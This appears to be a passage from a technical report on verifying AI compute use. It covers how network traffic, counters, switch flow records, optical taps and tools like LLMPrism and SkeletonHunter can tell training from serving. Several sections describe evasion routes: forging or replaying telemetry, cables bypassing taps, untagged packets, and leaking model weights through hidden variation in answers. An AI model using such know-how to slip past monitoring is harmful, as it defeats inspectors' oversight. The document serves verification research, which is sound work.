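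In June 2025, Mitra and colleagues at Nvidia described adoption of the separation at scale as still limited. By August 2026, Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *ARK*, had called it common practice and cited Moonshot AI's chatbot Kimi as a production example. SemiAnalysis now tests the separation together with wide expert parallelism in InferenceXv2, its benchmark of AI chips.

The separation means that the KV cache has to cross from one pool to the other. In SGLang, the decode server first reserves memory for it. The prefill server then processes the prompt and writes the cache directly into that memory over the network, in the background, while both machines continue with other requests. For most models the cache takes up

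2 × layers × KV heads × values per head × tokens × bytes per value,

where the 2 stands for a key and a value, and a KV head is one of the parallel sets of keys and values that each layer stores.

Han, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *Lynx*, calculate the size of the KV cache for one prompt of 131,072 tokens sent to Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open-weight model. They did not measure a transfer, but used the model's dimensions of 94 layers, four KV heads and 128 values per head. The cache comes to 23.5 GB in binary units, or 25.2 GB in the decimal units used for network speeds. Moving it at 100 Gb/s would take about two seconds.

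Other models need much more or much less. The table uses their figure and those of Zhao and colleagues for the cache per token, at two bytes per value.

| Model | Cache per token | 131,072-token prompt | Time on one 400 Gb/s link |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 9.2 GB | 0.18 s |
| Qwen3-235B | 193 KB | 25.2 GB | 0.50 s |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 328 KB | 42.9 GB | 0.86 s |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 516 KB | 67.6 GB | 1.35 s |

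A model's size is a poor predictor of the size of its bursts. DeepSeek-V3 has the most parameters of any model in the table but the smallest cache, because it compresses the keys and values it stores. Its successor, DeepSeek-V4, goes further by keeping ordinary entries for only the latest 128 tokens of a 10,000-token request, plus compressed entries for the whole text (LMSYS, 2026).

Operators can also compress the cache before sending it. Using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and prompts of 16,000 tokens, Han and colleagues found that halving the number of bits per value cut the wait for the first output token from 4.4 seconds to 2.3. Halving it again cut the wait to 1.4 seconds but made the answers noticeably worse. Their own system sends the most significant bits first, so that decode can begin, then the rest. One request then produces two overlapping streams.

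Prompts this long are far from typical. DeepSeek reports an average context of about 5,000 tokens during generation. The cache for that context is 350 MB, which takes seven milliseconds to send over a 400 Gb/s link. Each of its prefill nodes takes in an average of 73,700 tokens per second. Even if the cache for every token crossed the network, each GPU would send only about 0.65 GB per second on average, a small fraction of the expert-exchange traffic in decode. KV transfers matter to an observer mainly because a single long prompt can fill a link for a second or more.

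The burst is less sharp if the server starts sending the cache before prefill ends. Prefill finishes the cache one layer at a time, so a server can send the early layers while it computes the later ones. If the 25.2 GB cache took ten seconds to compute, for example, the transfer could run at about 2.5 GB per second throughout. Mitra and colleagues assume this overlap and conclude that existing data centre networks have enough bandwidth for DeepSeek-R1. They add that longer prompts need less bandwidth, because computing time grows faster than the cache.

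Han and colleagues are less optimistic because they consider slower links and models with larger caches, for which sending a layer's cache can take longer than computing the layer. Both conclusions are plausible for the systems they describe, so an observer could see either a short burst at full speed or a long flow at moderate speed.

*NetKV* (Ojewale, 2026) contrasts the fixed, repeated all-reduces of training with KV transfers, whose timing and size depend on users' requests. The destination also varies, because a scheduler picks a decode machine for each request based on how busy the machines are and what they already hold. If a machine has 90% of a prompt in its cache from an earlier request, only the remaining 10% has to move, which reduces a 10 GB transfer to 1 GB in one of Ojewale's examples.

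Serving nodes also load caches from storage. Over the 24 hours that DeepSeek describes, 342 billion of the system's 608 billion input tokens hit a cache on disk. At 70 KB per token, that is about 24 petabytes of reads in a day. DeepSeek's file system can deliver these caches to a single node at more than 40 GB per second, so a burst of traffic into a serving node may come from storage rather than from another GPU.

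### Loading and rearranging weights

A serving copy has to load its weights before it can answer requests. For a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight, this is 140 GB, the same size as the model's gradient. DeepSeek-V3 needs 671 GB at one byte per weight, and more when every GPU in a group gets its own copy of the attention layers. Loading the weights from shared storage causes a large burst of traffic into the node, while loading them from the node's own disk puts almost nothing on the network.

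Operators add and remove copies of a model as demand changes, which makes loading more frequent. DeepSeek runs its models on all available nodes during the day, then moves some of them to research and training at night. Over the 24 hours it reported, it used a peak of 278 nodes for serving and an average of about 227. The same machine can therefore load a model in the morning, serve it until the evening and join a training job overnight.

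Operators may also move GPUs between the prefill and decode pools. Mitra and colleagues simulated DeepSeek-R1 with different ratios of prefill to decode GPUs. A ratio of 3.5 worked well when users could tolerate slow output, and 0.5 worked well for fast output. A GPU that changes pools may need a different set of weights. In DeepSeek's layout, a GPU moving from prefill to decode would go from holding nine experts per layer to two.

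Expert rebalancing moves weights while the service is running. Users' questions don't spread evenly over the experts, so the other GPUs have to wait for the one with the most popular experts. vLLM records how many tokens each expert receives and, at a set interval, works out a better arrangement and moves the weights between GPUs. SGLang can load the new weights in the background from each node's main memory or disk, so its rebalancing need not use the network between nodes.

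DeepSeek-V3's dimensions show roughly how large a shuffle can be. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 values, or 44 MB at one byte per value. If every GPU in a 144-GPU decode group replaced both of its experts in all 58 expert layers, each would receive about 5 GB, and the whole group about 735 GB. A real rebalancing would usually move fewer experts, but it is still a serving transfer on the scale of the model's weights, repeated at regular intervals among a fixed group of chips.

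### The rhythm of decoding

Users send requests at irregular times, but on a busy server, batching removes most of this irregularity from the traffic between chips. Each decode pass goes through the same layers in the same order, picks one token per request, and starts again. When an answer is complete, another request takes its place, so the batch stays about the same size. Pandey and colleagues model the duration of a pass as the number of layers times the time per layer, plus a fixed amount for choosing tokens and for work on the host computer.

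The traffic therefore repeats on two timescales. DeepSeek's users received 20 to 22 tokens per second on average, so the model ran a pass about every 50 milliseconds, or somewhat less often when it produced more than one token per pass. Each pass goes through 61 layers, so the pattern within a pass repeats about every 0.8 milliseconds.

Faster systems shorten both periods. Zhao and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek-V3 needs at least 14.76 milliseconds per token on 400 Gb/s links, assuming communication is the only constraint. For a 72-GPU rack with much faster links, the theoretical minimum is 0.82 milliseconds. Training passes also repeat layer by layer, so periodic traffic alone doesn't distinguish training from serving.

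Engineering choices can make decoding traffic look even more regular. DeepSeek splits each batch into two halves and lets one half communicate while the other computes, which fills many of the gaps between all-to-alls. Si and colleagues note that engineers often pad messages because standard collectives require the message size in advance. Padded messages stay the same size even when the number of tokens changes.

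Expert parallelism also forces all the GPUs in a group to reach the token exchange together, because an expert may receive tokens from any of them. vLLM-Ascend's *多节点分布式处理(DeepSeek)*, a guide to running vLLM on several nodes of Huawei's Ascend chips, explains that a chip without requests performs dummy passes as long as any other chip in the group has work. A partly idle service can therefore show the synchronised activity that an observer might associate with training.

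### What passes between copies

Engineers also call this arrangement data parallelism, because each GPU, or small set of GPUs, has its own copy of the attention layers and works on different requests. The term can mislead someone looking for training. In the systems that Pandey and colleagues model, these partial copies exchange data only when they send tokens to experts. Other software adds small collectives for coordination. For example, vLLM can run an all-reduce to decide whether to split the batch, and vLLM-Ascend runs a collective every few passes to check whether any chip still has requests. Data-parallel chips can therefore run all-reduces during serving, but these need to carry only a few numbers.

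Complete copies of a dense model communicate with one another even less. Pandey and colleagues treat each copy as a separate service, with its own batch and timing. A router divides incoming requests among the copies, and a cached prompt may occasionally move from one to another. Sixty-four copies of a 70-billion-parameter model can answer users all day without exchanging anything as large as a gradient.

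## Choosing where to observe the network and how often

A gradient exchange is evidence of training only if it crosses the point where someone is measuring. In the example with 70 billion weights, an observer at the edge of a node would record the exchange, but an observer at the edge of the building would miss it, because all 64 copies of the model are inside the building.

### What crosses each boundary

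The table gives the average traffic each chip sends across several boundaries in two of the earlier examples. For the third row, we assume the training job runs in 72-GPU racks, each with eight copies of the model on 64 of its GPUs.

| Boundary | Training, 70 billion weights | DeepSeek-V3 decode |
|---|---|---|
| Between chips in a node | 60 GB/s | 1 GB/s |
| Edge of a node | 3.4 GB/s | 17 GB/s |
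| Edge of a rack (training) or an 18-node decode group (serving) | 0.4 GB/s | KV caches and users' text |
| Edge of the building | Very little | 0.4 MB/s |

The last serving figure, 0.77 gigabits per second for 256 GPUs, comes from Cankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, last updated in April 2026. Cankaya calculated it from DeepSeek's published output rates, assuming 250 bytes for each token sent to a user.

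The most useful place to measure traffic is just outside a single copy of the model. Traffic common to training and serving crosses any boundary that cuts through a copy, and a boundary that encloses several copies can miss the gradients they exchange. For example, the edge of a node is a misleading boundary for DeepSeek-V3 because a decode group spans more than one node.

A rack with fast internal links holds more copies of the model than an ordinary server does. With eight-GPU servers, eight nodes send 2.2 TB of gradient traffic through the switches in every training step. When the same eight copies share a rack, most of that traffic moves to the rack's internal links. If they are part of a larger ring, 276 GB per step still leaves the rack, an eighth of the previous amount. A job with only eight copies would send no gradients out of the rack.

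Google's pods can contain more than 9,000 of its AI chips, called TPUs. Cankaya points out that a frontier training run could finish inside one pod without sending any traffic through a tap at the pod's edge. Nvidia plans racks of 576 GPUs, and Cankaya expects that one rack could pretrain a model that would have counted as frontier in early 2026.

An inspector could instead require a smaller boundary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. That connection could carry a serving system's tokens but not gradients. Setting this up requires physical access to the machines but not to the code.

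### Inside the node

Tapping the links between chips would expose tensor-parallel traffic and any gradient exchange within a rack. Baker and colleagues consider this very difficult because the links carry terabytes per second and Nvidia's NVLink is proprietary. Many of the links are also copper. An inspector can split the light in an optical fibre, but a copper tap has to read the electrical signal and resend it. Current devices that do this add about 60 nanoseconds at each hop. Alternatively, the manufacturer could build a copying function into its switch chips. Cankaya expects either approach to be costly and to take at least a year to reach manufacturing.

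Reading counters already in the hardware adds far less overhead. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of them on Nvidia GPUs once a second without measurably slowing the workload. Two give the data rate in each direction over PCIe, the connection between a GPU and the rest of its server. The other seven measure things such as power, temperature and memory use. A PCIe reading doesn't show whether the data went to another node or only to the server's own memory.

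Counters on the network cards avoid that ambiguity because they cover only what enters and leaves the node, but they add gradients, pipeline transfers, expert exchanges and KV caches into one total. *An End-to-End Assurance Framework for AI/ML Workloads in Datacenters* (2025) also lists counters for queue pairs, the connections through which network cards read and write the memory of other machines. These can help separate the traffic by the machine at the other end.

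### Flow records from switches

Switches can provide the addresses that a plain byte counter lacks. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method, ERSPAN, in which a switch copies the relevant parts of passing packets to a separate storage server. The resulting flow records typically give the start time, source, destination, size and duration of each transfer, and the switches it passed through. This method requires no changes to the customer's code and has minimal effect on running jobs. LLMPrism has used such records to diagnose slow training jobs on a production platform since October 2024.

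Most providers of training platforms already monitor their switches, so their extra cost is mainly storage and analysis. They also control the measurements independently of their customers, though a treaty inspector would still have to rely on the provider.

Tensor traffic inside a server doesn't reach the switches, so Jiang and colleagues need a map of the cluster to tell which GPUs are in the same machine. A single switch may also carry only part of an exchange. According to *Mycroft* (2025), which presents a tracing tool for training jobs, the flows of one collective can use different network cards and paths. An observer has to combine records from all those paths before comparing the total with the size of a gradient.

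Some switches record only a sample of packets, which is enough to measure large transfers. If each packet carries 4 KB and the switch records one in 10,000, the 34.5 GB that a chip sends in one training step leaves about 860 samples, enough to estimate the transfer's size to within a few per cent. An 8 KB all-reduce message from decoding fills two packets, and the switch would usually record neither, although many such messages together would still show up in the total.

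### Optical taps

An inspector who doesn't want to rely on the operator's switches can tap the fibres between them. A passive splitter diverts some of the light, perhaps 10%, to a monitoring device and lets the rest continue without delay. The splitter needs no power or software and cannot alter the traffic.

Diverting 10% of the light to a monitoring device weakens the signal by 0.46 decibels, and imperfections and splices add up to 0.3 more. Cankaya calculates that the long-range fibre common between pods can tolerate this loss. The cheaper multimode fibre common inside pods mostly cannot, so operators would have to replace the optical transceivers at one level of the network. Cankaya estimates the cost at about 0.1% of the data centre's total if the buyer specifies the change at the outset, and about 1% as a retrofit. Measurements show that some of Meta's optical links already run on weak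 signals, and Cankaya infers that losing even half a decibel would raise the failure rate across a large fleet. The faster links now coming into use would probably also need an amplifier for the monitoring device.

Cankaya's design puts splitters on all 256 links that carry traffic out of a 256-GPU unit. An optical switch connects one randomly chosen link at a time to a processor that records about 0.01% of the traffic. The parts cost about $25,000, or 0.2% of the unit's estimated price of $12 million. Tapping at lower levels of the network raises the estimated cost to as much as 1.5% of the unit's price.

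This design works better for checking the contents of a few transfers than for finding a synchronised burst. In the training example, gradients fill a link 7% of the time, so a single look at a random moment would probably miss them. Sixty looks at links that carry gradients have about a 99% chance of catching at least one exchange. The sampler still couldn't show that 64 machines were sending at the same time, because it never observes them together.

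Another option is to tap storage traffic and record which models and datasets the chips load and when they save checkpoints. Checkpoints are a useful sign of training because a serving system has little reason to write such large files. This would cost 0.3–0.5% as much as the data centre according to the note's main text, or 0.6–0.75% according to its appendix.

All these estimates cover materials only and leave out the physical security needed to stop an operator from routing cables around the taps. Supply could be a bigger obstacle than price. At one optical switch per 256 GPUs, the world's stock of about 15 million H100-equivalents would need about 58,600 switches. Manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023, and a forecast that Cankaya cites puts production at just over 50,000 in 2029.

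### The outer edge of the building

Taps at the edge of the building are the cheapest because so little traffic crosses it. Cankaya estimates that they would cost $885,000 for a 200,000-GPU site, even after multiplying the expected traffic by 100. That is just under 0.01% of the site's cost of about $9.3 billion.

An observer at the edge of a site can record users' prompts, the model's answers and the operator's commands, but gradients would cross that edge only if a job spanned several sites. Taps there are therefore more useful for checking what an operator has declared than for telling training from serving. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would make it hard to get the results of undeclared work out of the building. The device would overwrite the parts of packet headers that could carry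 hidden messages, release packets on a fixed schedule, and compute a fingerprint of their contents for the inspector.

An operator could still leak information by hiding it in small variations of the model's answers. The paper's estimate is 0.1 bits per token. For a 200,000-GPU cluster at full output, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. The design still needs testing on real hardware. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

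### How often to measure

The 70-billion-parameter job sends its gradients in a burst of about 0.7 seconds every 10 seconds. The table shows the average rates that a monitor on one chip's network connection would report at three intervals, if the first burst begins with the first reading.

| Interval | Successive readings |
|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 50 GB/s for 690 readings, then zero for 9,310 |
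| 1 second | 34.5 GB/s once, then zero nine times |
| 15 seconds | 4.6, 2.3, 4.6, 2.3 GB/s and so on |

Millisecond readings preserve the length and height of a traffic burst. They also let an observer check whether different machines start sending together, if the machines' clocks agree.

One-second readings show the 10-second rhythm of training steps but not how traffic varies within each second. A reading of 34.5 GB/s could come from a link running at full speed for 0.69 seconds or at 69% of its speed for the whole second. This loss of detail can help tell training from serving, because it averages out the 50-millisecond rhythm of decoding while the training steps remain visible. Jobs with steps shorter than about two seconds would need more frequent readings.

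At 15-second intervals, individual bursts are no longer visible. The readings stay near the average of 3.45 GB/s and alternate only because some intervals contain two bursts and others one, which falsely suggests a 30-second cycle. With five-second steps, every interval would contain three bursts and the line would be flat, as it would be for a serving system with a constant flow. A 15-second interval is realistic, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, used one in its experiment on traffic between model copies.

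NVIDIA, which sells monitoring equipment, says that traditional systems often miss events that last milliseconds because they query devices every few seconds or minutes. Its newer products stream readings continuously from switches, network cards and GPUs.

A cumulative byte counter gives the full total however rarely someone reads it. Two readings a day apart would show that each chip in the training example had sent 298 terabytes. That is enough to enforce a limit on volume, but not to distinguish training from serving, because a steady serving flow of 3.45 GB/s would produce the same total.

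### Recording content or metadata

Recording everything that passes a tap is impractical. Traffic at 100 GB per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds. The recordings would also contain activations and gradients, which developers have strong reasons to keep secret.

One compromise is to give the inspector only hashes, short fingerprints that change completely if the data changes at all. The operator keeps the original data and, if challenged, submits it to a secure facility, which checks it against the hash. This could work at the edge of the building and for storage traffic. It works less well for gradients, because an operator can't store them all, and recomputing them may give slightly different numbers and so a different hash. Cankaya suggests that the taps could instead store small samples of the data.

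Metadata such as the sizes, times and addresses of transfers takes up much less space than their content, and telling training from serving depends mainly on metadata. Encryption hides the content of a transfer but leaves its approximate size and timing visible. Nvidia's plans to encrypt more of the traffic between its chips are therefore a greater problem for inspectors who want to check content than for those who use only metadata.

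An observer can still learn a good deal about a model from metadata. Suppose flow records show 64 nodes each sending 276 GB per step to the others. Dividing by 2 × 63/64 gives a gradient of 140 GB, or 70 billion weights at two bytes each. The records also show the number of machines and the length of each step. Cloud customers often withhold their machine counts and parallel layouts from the provider, and Jiang and colleagues designed LLMPrism to work without that information.

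At the network's outer edge, metadata can expose users' conversations too. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an attack by Weiss and colleagues that used the lengths of encrypted tokens to reconstruct 27% of a chatbot's responses and infer the topic of 53%. Expert traffic may carry a similar risk. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites work that reconstructed users' text from which experts processed each token. Flow records that combine thousands of tokens should reveal much less than records of the experts used for each one.

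### Trusting the measurement

Whether a counter is good evidence depends on who could have changed it. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two kinds of evader. A cloud customer controls the software running on rented machines but not the host system or the hardware, so the provider can trust its own readings. A company that owns the data centre controls everything, including the software that reads the counters.

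Gargiulo and Kulp point out that such a company could invent readings, or replay a recording of permitted work while running something else. Better analysis would not help, because the data would be false. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues add in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that current GPUs offer little telemetry that outsiders can trust. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but for cases where the data centre's owner may try to cheat, they assume protected hardware that prevents anyone from switching off the monitoring, altering the counters or feeding in false readings.

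An inspector can also bring independent equipment. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one GPU and sampled the current 10 million times a second. The chip's own counters update only tens of times a second. They used the probe's signal to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The probe measures electricity rather than communication, but the operator can't change its readings without changing how the GPU runs. Using it would require access to the hardware and probably continuous monitoring on site.

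Network taps offer similar independence, but the operator has to trust that the inspector won't use the device to steal secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple, open design, scan the devices for anything added, and put them in tamper-evident enclosures that inspectors check at random. Cankaya and colleagues place another passive splitter on the line that carries the hashes to the inspector. The operator can then recompute each hash and confirm that nothing else is leaving, so the two sides don't need a processor they both trust. Neither precaution stops the operator from laying a cable that bypasses the tap, so inspectors would also have to check the wiring.

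## Recovering jobs and parallel groups from flow records

To interpret a list of transfers, an observer has to work out which chips belong to the same job and which of them hold copies of the same part of the model. Cloud providers already do this to find faults, because one bad cable can stall a job on thousands of chips. Two systems built for this, LLMPrism and SkeletonHunter, show how much of a training job's structure an outsider can recover from traffic metadata.

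### Grouping chips by their flows

Jiang and colleagues, at Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, designed LLMPrism to work from flow records and a map of which chips share a server. For example, suppose a job runs on six nodes, each with two chips called a and b. The job trains three copies of a model, each split into two pipeline stages.

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
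| Copy 1 | Node 1 | Node 2 |
| Copy 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
| Copy 3 | Node 5 | Node 6 |

The two chips in a node share a stage through tensor parallelism. The observer knows none of this at the start.

LLMPrism first puts chips that exchange flows in the same cluster. Chip 1a sends activations to 2a and gradients to 3a, so all three belong to one cluster. Further links add 4a, 5a and 6a. The b chips form a second cluster in the same way. No flow connects the two clusters, because tensor-parallel traffic stays inside the nodes.

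The program then merges clusters that occupy the same servers. Both clusters here use nodes 1 to 6, so they become one job with 12 chips. This step could mistakenly combine separate jobs if two customers each rented half the chips in the same set of servers.

The observer next applies change-point detection, a family of statistical methods that find when a series of measurements starts to behave differently. Chips 1a and 3a exchange nothing for several seconds, then several large flows in quick succession, then nothing again. Each burst shows that another training step has reached its gradient exchange. The observer doesn't need to know in advance how long a step takes.

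Once the steps are marked, LLMPrism compares the sizes of the flows between each pair of chips within a step. It labels the pair pipeline-parallel if the sizes are the same and data-parallel if they differ. Pipeline transfers are the same size because they carry activations for micro-batches of equal size. Data-parallel chips exchange gradients, which training software usually sends in several portions as they become ready, and the portions often differ in size. The table shows what the records might contain for four of the pairs.

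| Pair | Flow sizes in one step | First label |
|---|---|---|
| 1a and 2a | 50 MB, eight times | Pipeline |
| 1a and 3a | 400, 400 and 160 MB | Data |
| 3a and 5a | 400, 400 and 160 MB | Data |
| 5a and 1a | 400 and 400 MB (one record lost) | Pipeline |

The last label is wrong, and LLMPrism corrects it by transitivity. If 1a and 3a hold the same part of the model in different copies, and so do 3a and 5a, then 5a and 1a must also hold the same part, which makes them a data-parallel pair.

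The observer now knows that the job has three copies of the model, each on four chips. In a ring of three, each chip sends 4/3 of the data it is combining. The 960 MB that 1a sends to 3a means each chip holds a 720 MB gradient, or 2.88 GB for the whole copy. At two bytes per weight, the model has about 1.4 billion weights.

On a platform with 2,880 GPUs, LLMPrism found 19 jobs. Jiang and colleagues tested the labels on five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, using one minute of records. The labels were 96% accurate before the transitivity correction and 100% accurate after it. LLMPrism's reconstructed timelines were accurate to within 0.3%, or about 25 milliseconds in an 8.4-second step.

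The size rule may work less well for other training layouts. Under full sharding, chips gather the weights of one layer after another, and most layers of a dense model are the same size, so these gathers could look like pipeline transfers. Transitivity would not help if the rule mislabelled every pair in the group, because transitivity needs some correct data-parallel labels to start from. Expert-parallel flows are uneven in size, so a rule with only two labels would tend to mislabel them as data-parallel.

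### Matching bursts between network cards

An observer can also infer groups without knowing who sends data to whom. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Alibaba Cloud has run since March 2024 on a training service with more than 40,000 GPUs and as many network cards. The system sends small test messages between cards to find broken or slow connections.

Testing every pair takes too long. One round of tests took 34 minutes for a job with 2,048 cards, but a collective fails if a connection is down for more than four seconds. Liu and colleagues wanted to test only the connections that the job uses. Reading the details of those connections would have required changing the network software inside customers' containers (the isolated environments in which customers run their code), which they ruled out for privacy, security and stability reasons. Instead, they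 used the throughput of each network card, measured once a second.

Their example trace follows four cards in one container for 900 seconds. Throughput repeatedly rises to as much as 15 Gb/s and then falls to almost nothing. These are one-second averages, and the true peaks come close to the full speed of the link, which is 200 or 400 Gb/s in the cluster that Liu and colleagues evaluated.

SkeletonHunter turns each card's readings into frequency features with a short-time Fourier transform. This method cuts the series into slices and calculates how strongly each slice repeats at different frequencies. Two cards that hold the same part of the model in different copies do the same work on different text, so their bursts have nearly the same pattern. A clustering algorithm puts cards with similar patterns into the same group, subject to three rules:

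- The groups should be as nearly equal in size as possible.
- The typical group size must divide the total number of cards exactly.
- Two cards in the same server cannot belong to the same group.

The last rule matters because chips that share a layer through tensor parallelism also follow the same schedule, so their bursts could match as closely as those of chips in different copies.

The number of GPUs in a group equals the number of model copies. Liu and colleagues describe a 512-GPU job with eight copies, each split into eight pipeline stages of eight GPUs. Correct clustering would produce 64 groups of eight GPUs, and dividing 512 by the group size gives 64 GPUs per copy. Small differences in the timing of the bursts then show the order of the pipeline stages, since a burst reaches earlier stages first.

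The inferred layout shortens the list of connections to test. Each card has 511 possible partners in the job. Communication software normally sends data between servers only through cards in the same position, such as the third card in each server, which leaves about 64 partners. In practice a card needs only nine, which matches seven counterparts in the other copies of the model plus the pipeline stages before and after. With 2,048 cards, a round of tests on the shortened list took 25 seconds.

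SkeletonHunter starts with more information than LLMPrism. The provider knows which cards it assigned to each customer's task, so SkeletonHunter doesn't have to work out which cards belong to the same job. Customers also tend to request a few standard numbers of GPUs, such as 128, 512 or 1,024, which limits the possible layouts. An inspector with independent taps would have neither advantage and would first need to group the chips by their flows.

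The best-known result from the deployment is that the system detected network failures with a precision of 98.2% and a recall of 99.3%. It found 4,816 failures between March and August 2024. These figures do not measure how often it inferred the right number of model copies, which Liu and colleagues do not report. The high recall is some indirect evidence that the inference worked, since testing the wrong connections would miss failures on the right ones. But the researchers learned of missed failures from customers, who may not report them all. The system could also find every failure by testing too many connections, even if it had the layout wrong.

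Liu and colleagues say that the inferred connections may be inaccurate when a customer is only debugging a model or testing communication software. New forms of parallelism can also prevent the program from grouping the cards correctly. Short jobs are common on the service, where more than half of all containers last less than an hour. A job's containers can take up to ten minutes to start, so machines that begin sending at different times may still belong to the same job.

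### Steps of uneven length

Training steps vary in length more than an idealised trace suggests. In *Holmes*, Yao, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied jobs on a Tencent cluster with more than 10,000 GPUs. Over 600 steps of a job on 4,096 GPUs, steps took 8.40 seconds on average and ranged from about 8.18 to 9.45 seconds. In another job, 39 of 1,000 steps were abnormally long, and one took 1.96 times the average. The causes included slow GPUs, faulty network links and congestion from other jobs.

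If an observer divided a recording into steps of exactly 8.40 seconds, one such delay would put every later boundary off by almost a whole step. Change-point detection avoids this problem by looking for each boundary separately. Frequency methods can handle gradual changes by analysing one slice at a time, but the slices have to be long. A slice of T seconds can separate two frequencies only if they differ by at least about 1/T. On Alibaba's service, where a training step typically lasts about 30 seconds, an observer would need about five and a half minutes of data to distinguish a 30-second cycle from a 33-second one.

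Larger jobs are also less regular. Yao and colleagues define irregular steps as those at least 10% longer than average. These made up 17% of all steps with 8,192 GPUs, nearly three times the share with 352 GPUs. A method that relies on regular step timing could therefore have more trouble with the large jobs that most concern a regulator.

Holmes finds the source of a delay by reading logs of the communication operations, which is more intrusive than collecting flow records. Monitoring can also cause the irregularity it is meant to find. One of Tencent's jobs lost 16.7% of its throughput because a new version of the company's network monitor took processor time from the training software.

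### Equal volumes at every step

The volume of a gradient exchange is steadier than its timing. *FlowPulse* (Krebs, Gavrilenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this regularity, which it calls temporal symmetry, to find faults. In every step, the same chips exchange the same amounts of data in the same all-reduce, so each switch port should carry almost the same total. If some chips start late, the bytes arrive later but their total stays the same.

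The system is for networks that spread the packets of each flow over all available paths. In these networks, leaf switches connect to the machines and spine switches connect the leaf switches to one another. If one chip sends d bytes to another through s spine switches, and faults have made f of them unusable for that pair, each of the others carries

d/(s − f) bytes.

In the earlier example of a model with 70 billion weights, each chip sends 34.5 GB per step. With 16 spine switches, each switch would carry 2.16 GB of this. If one became unusable, the others would carry 2.30 GB each. FlowPulse reports a fault when the volume differs from its prediction by more than 1%.

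Krebs and colleagues tested this only in simulation, with 32 leaf switches and 16 spine switches. The program made no errors when the faulty link dropped at least 1.5% of its packets, but became less reliable with smaller losses. It needs the communication software to tag all-reduce packets with the training step number and give them priority over other traffic. An operator who wanted to hide training could leave out the tags.

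An inspector could instead add up the flow records between two step boundaries and compare the totals across steps. A 1% threshold would probably be too strict, since the totals would include checkpoints and other untagged traffic. Comparing totals would still be more robust than comparing peak throughput, which depends on how well the chips are synchronised.

Other collectives in a training step are repetitive too. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) studied workloads on up to 4,096 GPUs and found that the collectives within a step fall into a small number of distinct types. Analysing each type once and then combining the results reduced the work of the study by a factor of up to a hundred. The all-to-alls of expert parallelism fit this pattern less well, and Krebs and colleagues leave them to future work.

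### Serving traffic under the same rules

LLMPrism, SkeletonHunter and FlowPulse all assume that the jobs they analyse are training, so their accuracy does not measure how often they would misclassify serving as training. On a platform with no serving jobs, a program that labelled every job as training would be 100% accurate.

LLMPrism's first step would group the chips of a serving system just as readily. The 144 GPUs in one of DeepSeek's decode groups constantly send tokens to one another's experts, so they would form a single cluster. KV cache transfers could then join that cluster to the prefill machines. Because the scheduler picks a decode machine for each request, a longer recording would contain more of these links, and the apparent job might keep growing. But if each copy of a dense model fits inside one node, 64 copies serving users may exchange no flows, and LLMPrism would find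 no job on those machines.

The labels would also be misleading. Expert exchanges in serving vary in size from pass to pass, so the size rule would probably classify many of them as data-parallel. Transitivity could then spread that label to the remaining pairs in the group. A decode group might end up labeled as a large data-parallel training job, although its chips never exchange gradients. If the serving software pads its messages to a fixed size, the size rule would classify the traffic as pipeline-parallel instead.

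SkeletonHunter could make a similar mistake for a different reason. One-second readings average out the 50-millisecond rhythm of decoding, but they still show demand rising and falling over minutes. Traffic on cards that serve the same users would rise and fall together. The clustering algorithm would look for equal groups among these cards and treat the group size as the number of model copies. A safeguard that Liu and colleagues suggest for training jobs might help. Before using an inferred layout, the program could check whether the layout still matches the actual bursts.

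Periodicity may not be enough to tell training from serving by the traffic between chips, because batched decoding is also periodic. *AI Inference Fabric Benchmarking* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, contrasts the predictable, periodic collectives of training with the bursty requests and responses of serving. This describes traffic between users and a serving system fairly well, but it fits traffic between chips less well. Serving can also show temporal symmetry. If tensor parallelism splits a model across nodes, every decode pass sends the same number of bytes as long as the batch size stays the same.

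The parts of these methods that don't depend on the type of job can still show an inspector which chips communicate, how large and stable their groups are, when they exchange data and how much they send. The inspector then needs further tests of timing, volume and topology to decide whether the job is training or serving.

### Studies that include serving

To measure false alarms, researchers need examples of serving in their data. Zhejiang Lab's published network traces come only from training jobs. Several newer studies include serving, but they use measurements of electrical power or readings from the chip instead of flow records.

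Rahman and Tajdari used 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised as something else, along with 40 inference workloads and 19 that involved no machine learning. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 models, each ten times during inference and ten times during each of three ordinary kinds of training. They added 250 recordings of non-AI programs and 680 of attempts at evasion.

Gargiulo and Kulp also used the inference recordings to set their detector's sensitivity. One of its rules can change a verdict from inference to training if the power signal contains a deep dip. They chose the lowest threshold at which this rule produced no false alarms on their ordinary inference and non-AI recordings. The absence of false alarms on those recordings therefore results from how they set the threshold, and only new recordings could show how often the rule raises false alarms in practice.

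These studies also have to decide what counts as an example of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) divides its recordings into five-second windows and counts a window as training only if it contains a complete optimizer step. It excludes windows with only part of a step from its detection rates. That works for short steps on a single GPU, but a five-second window cannot contain one of the 8.4-second steps that Yao and colleagues measured. LLMPrism's one-minute recordings would contain at least six complete steps of that length.

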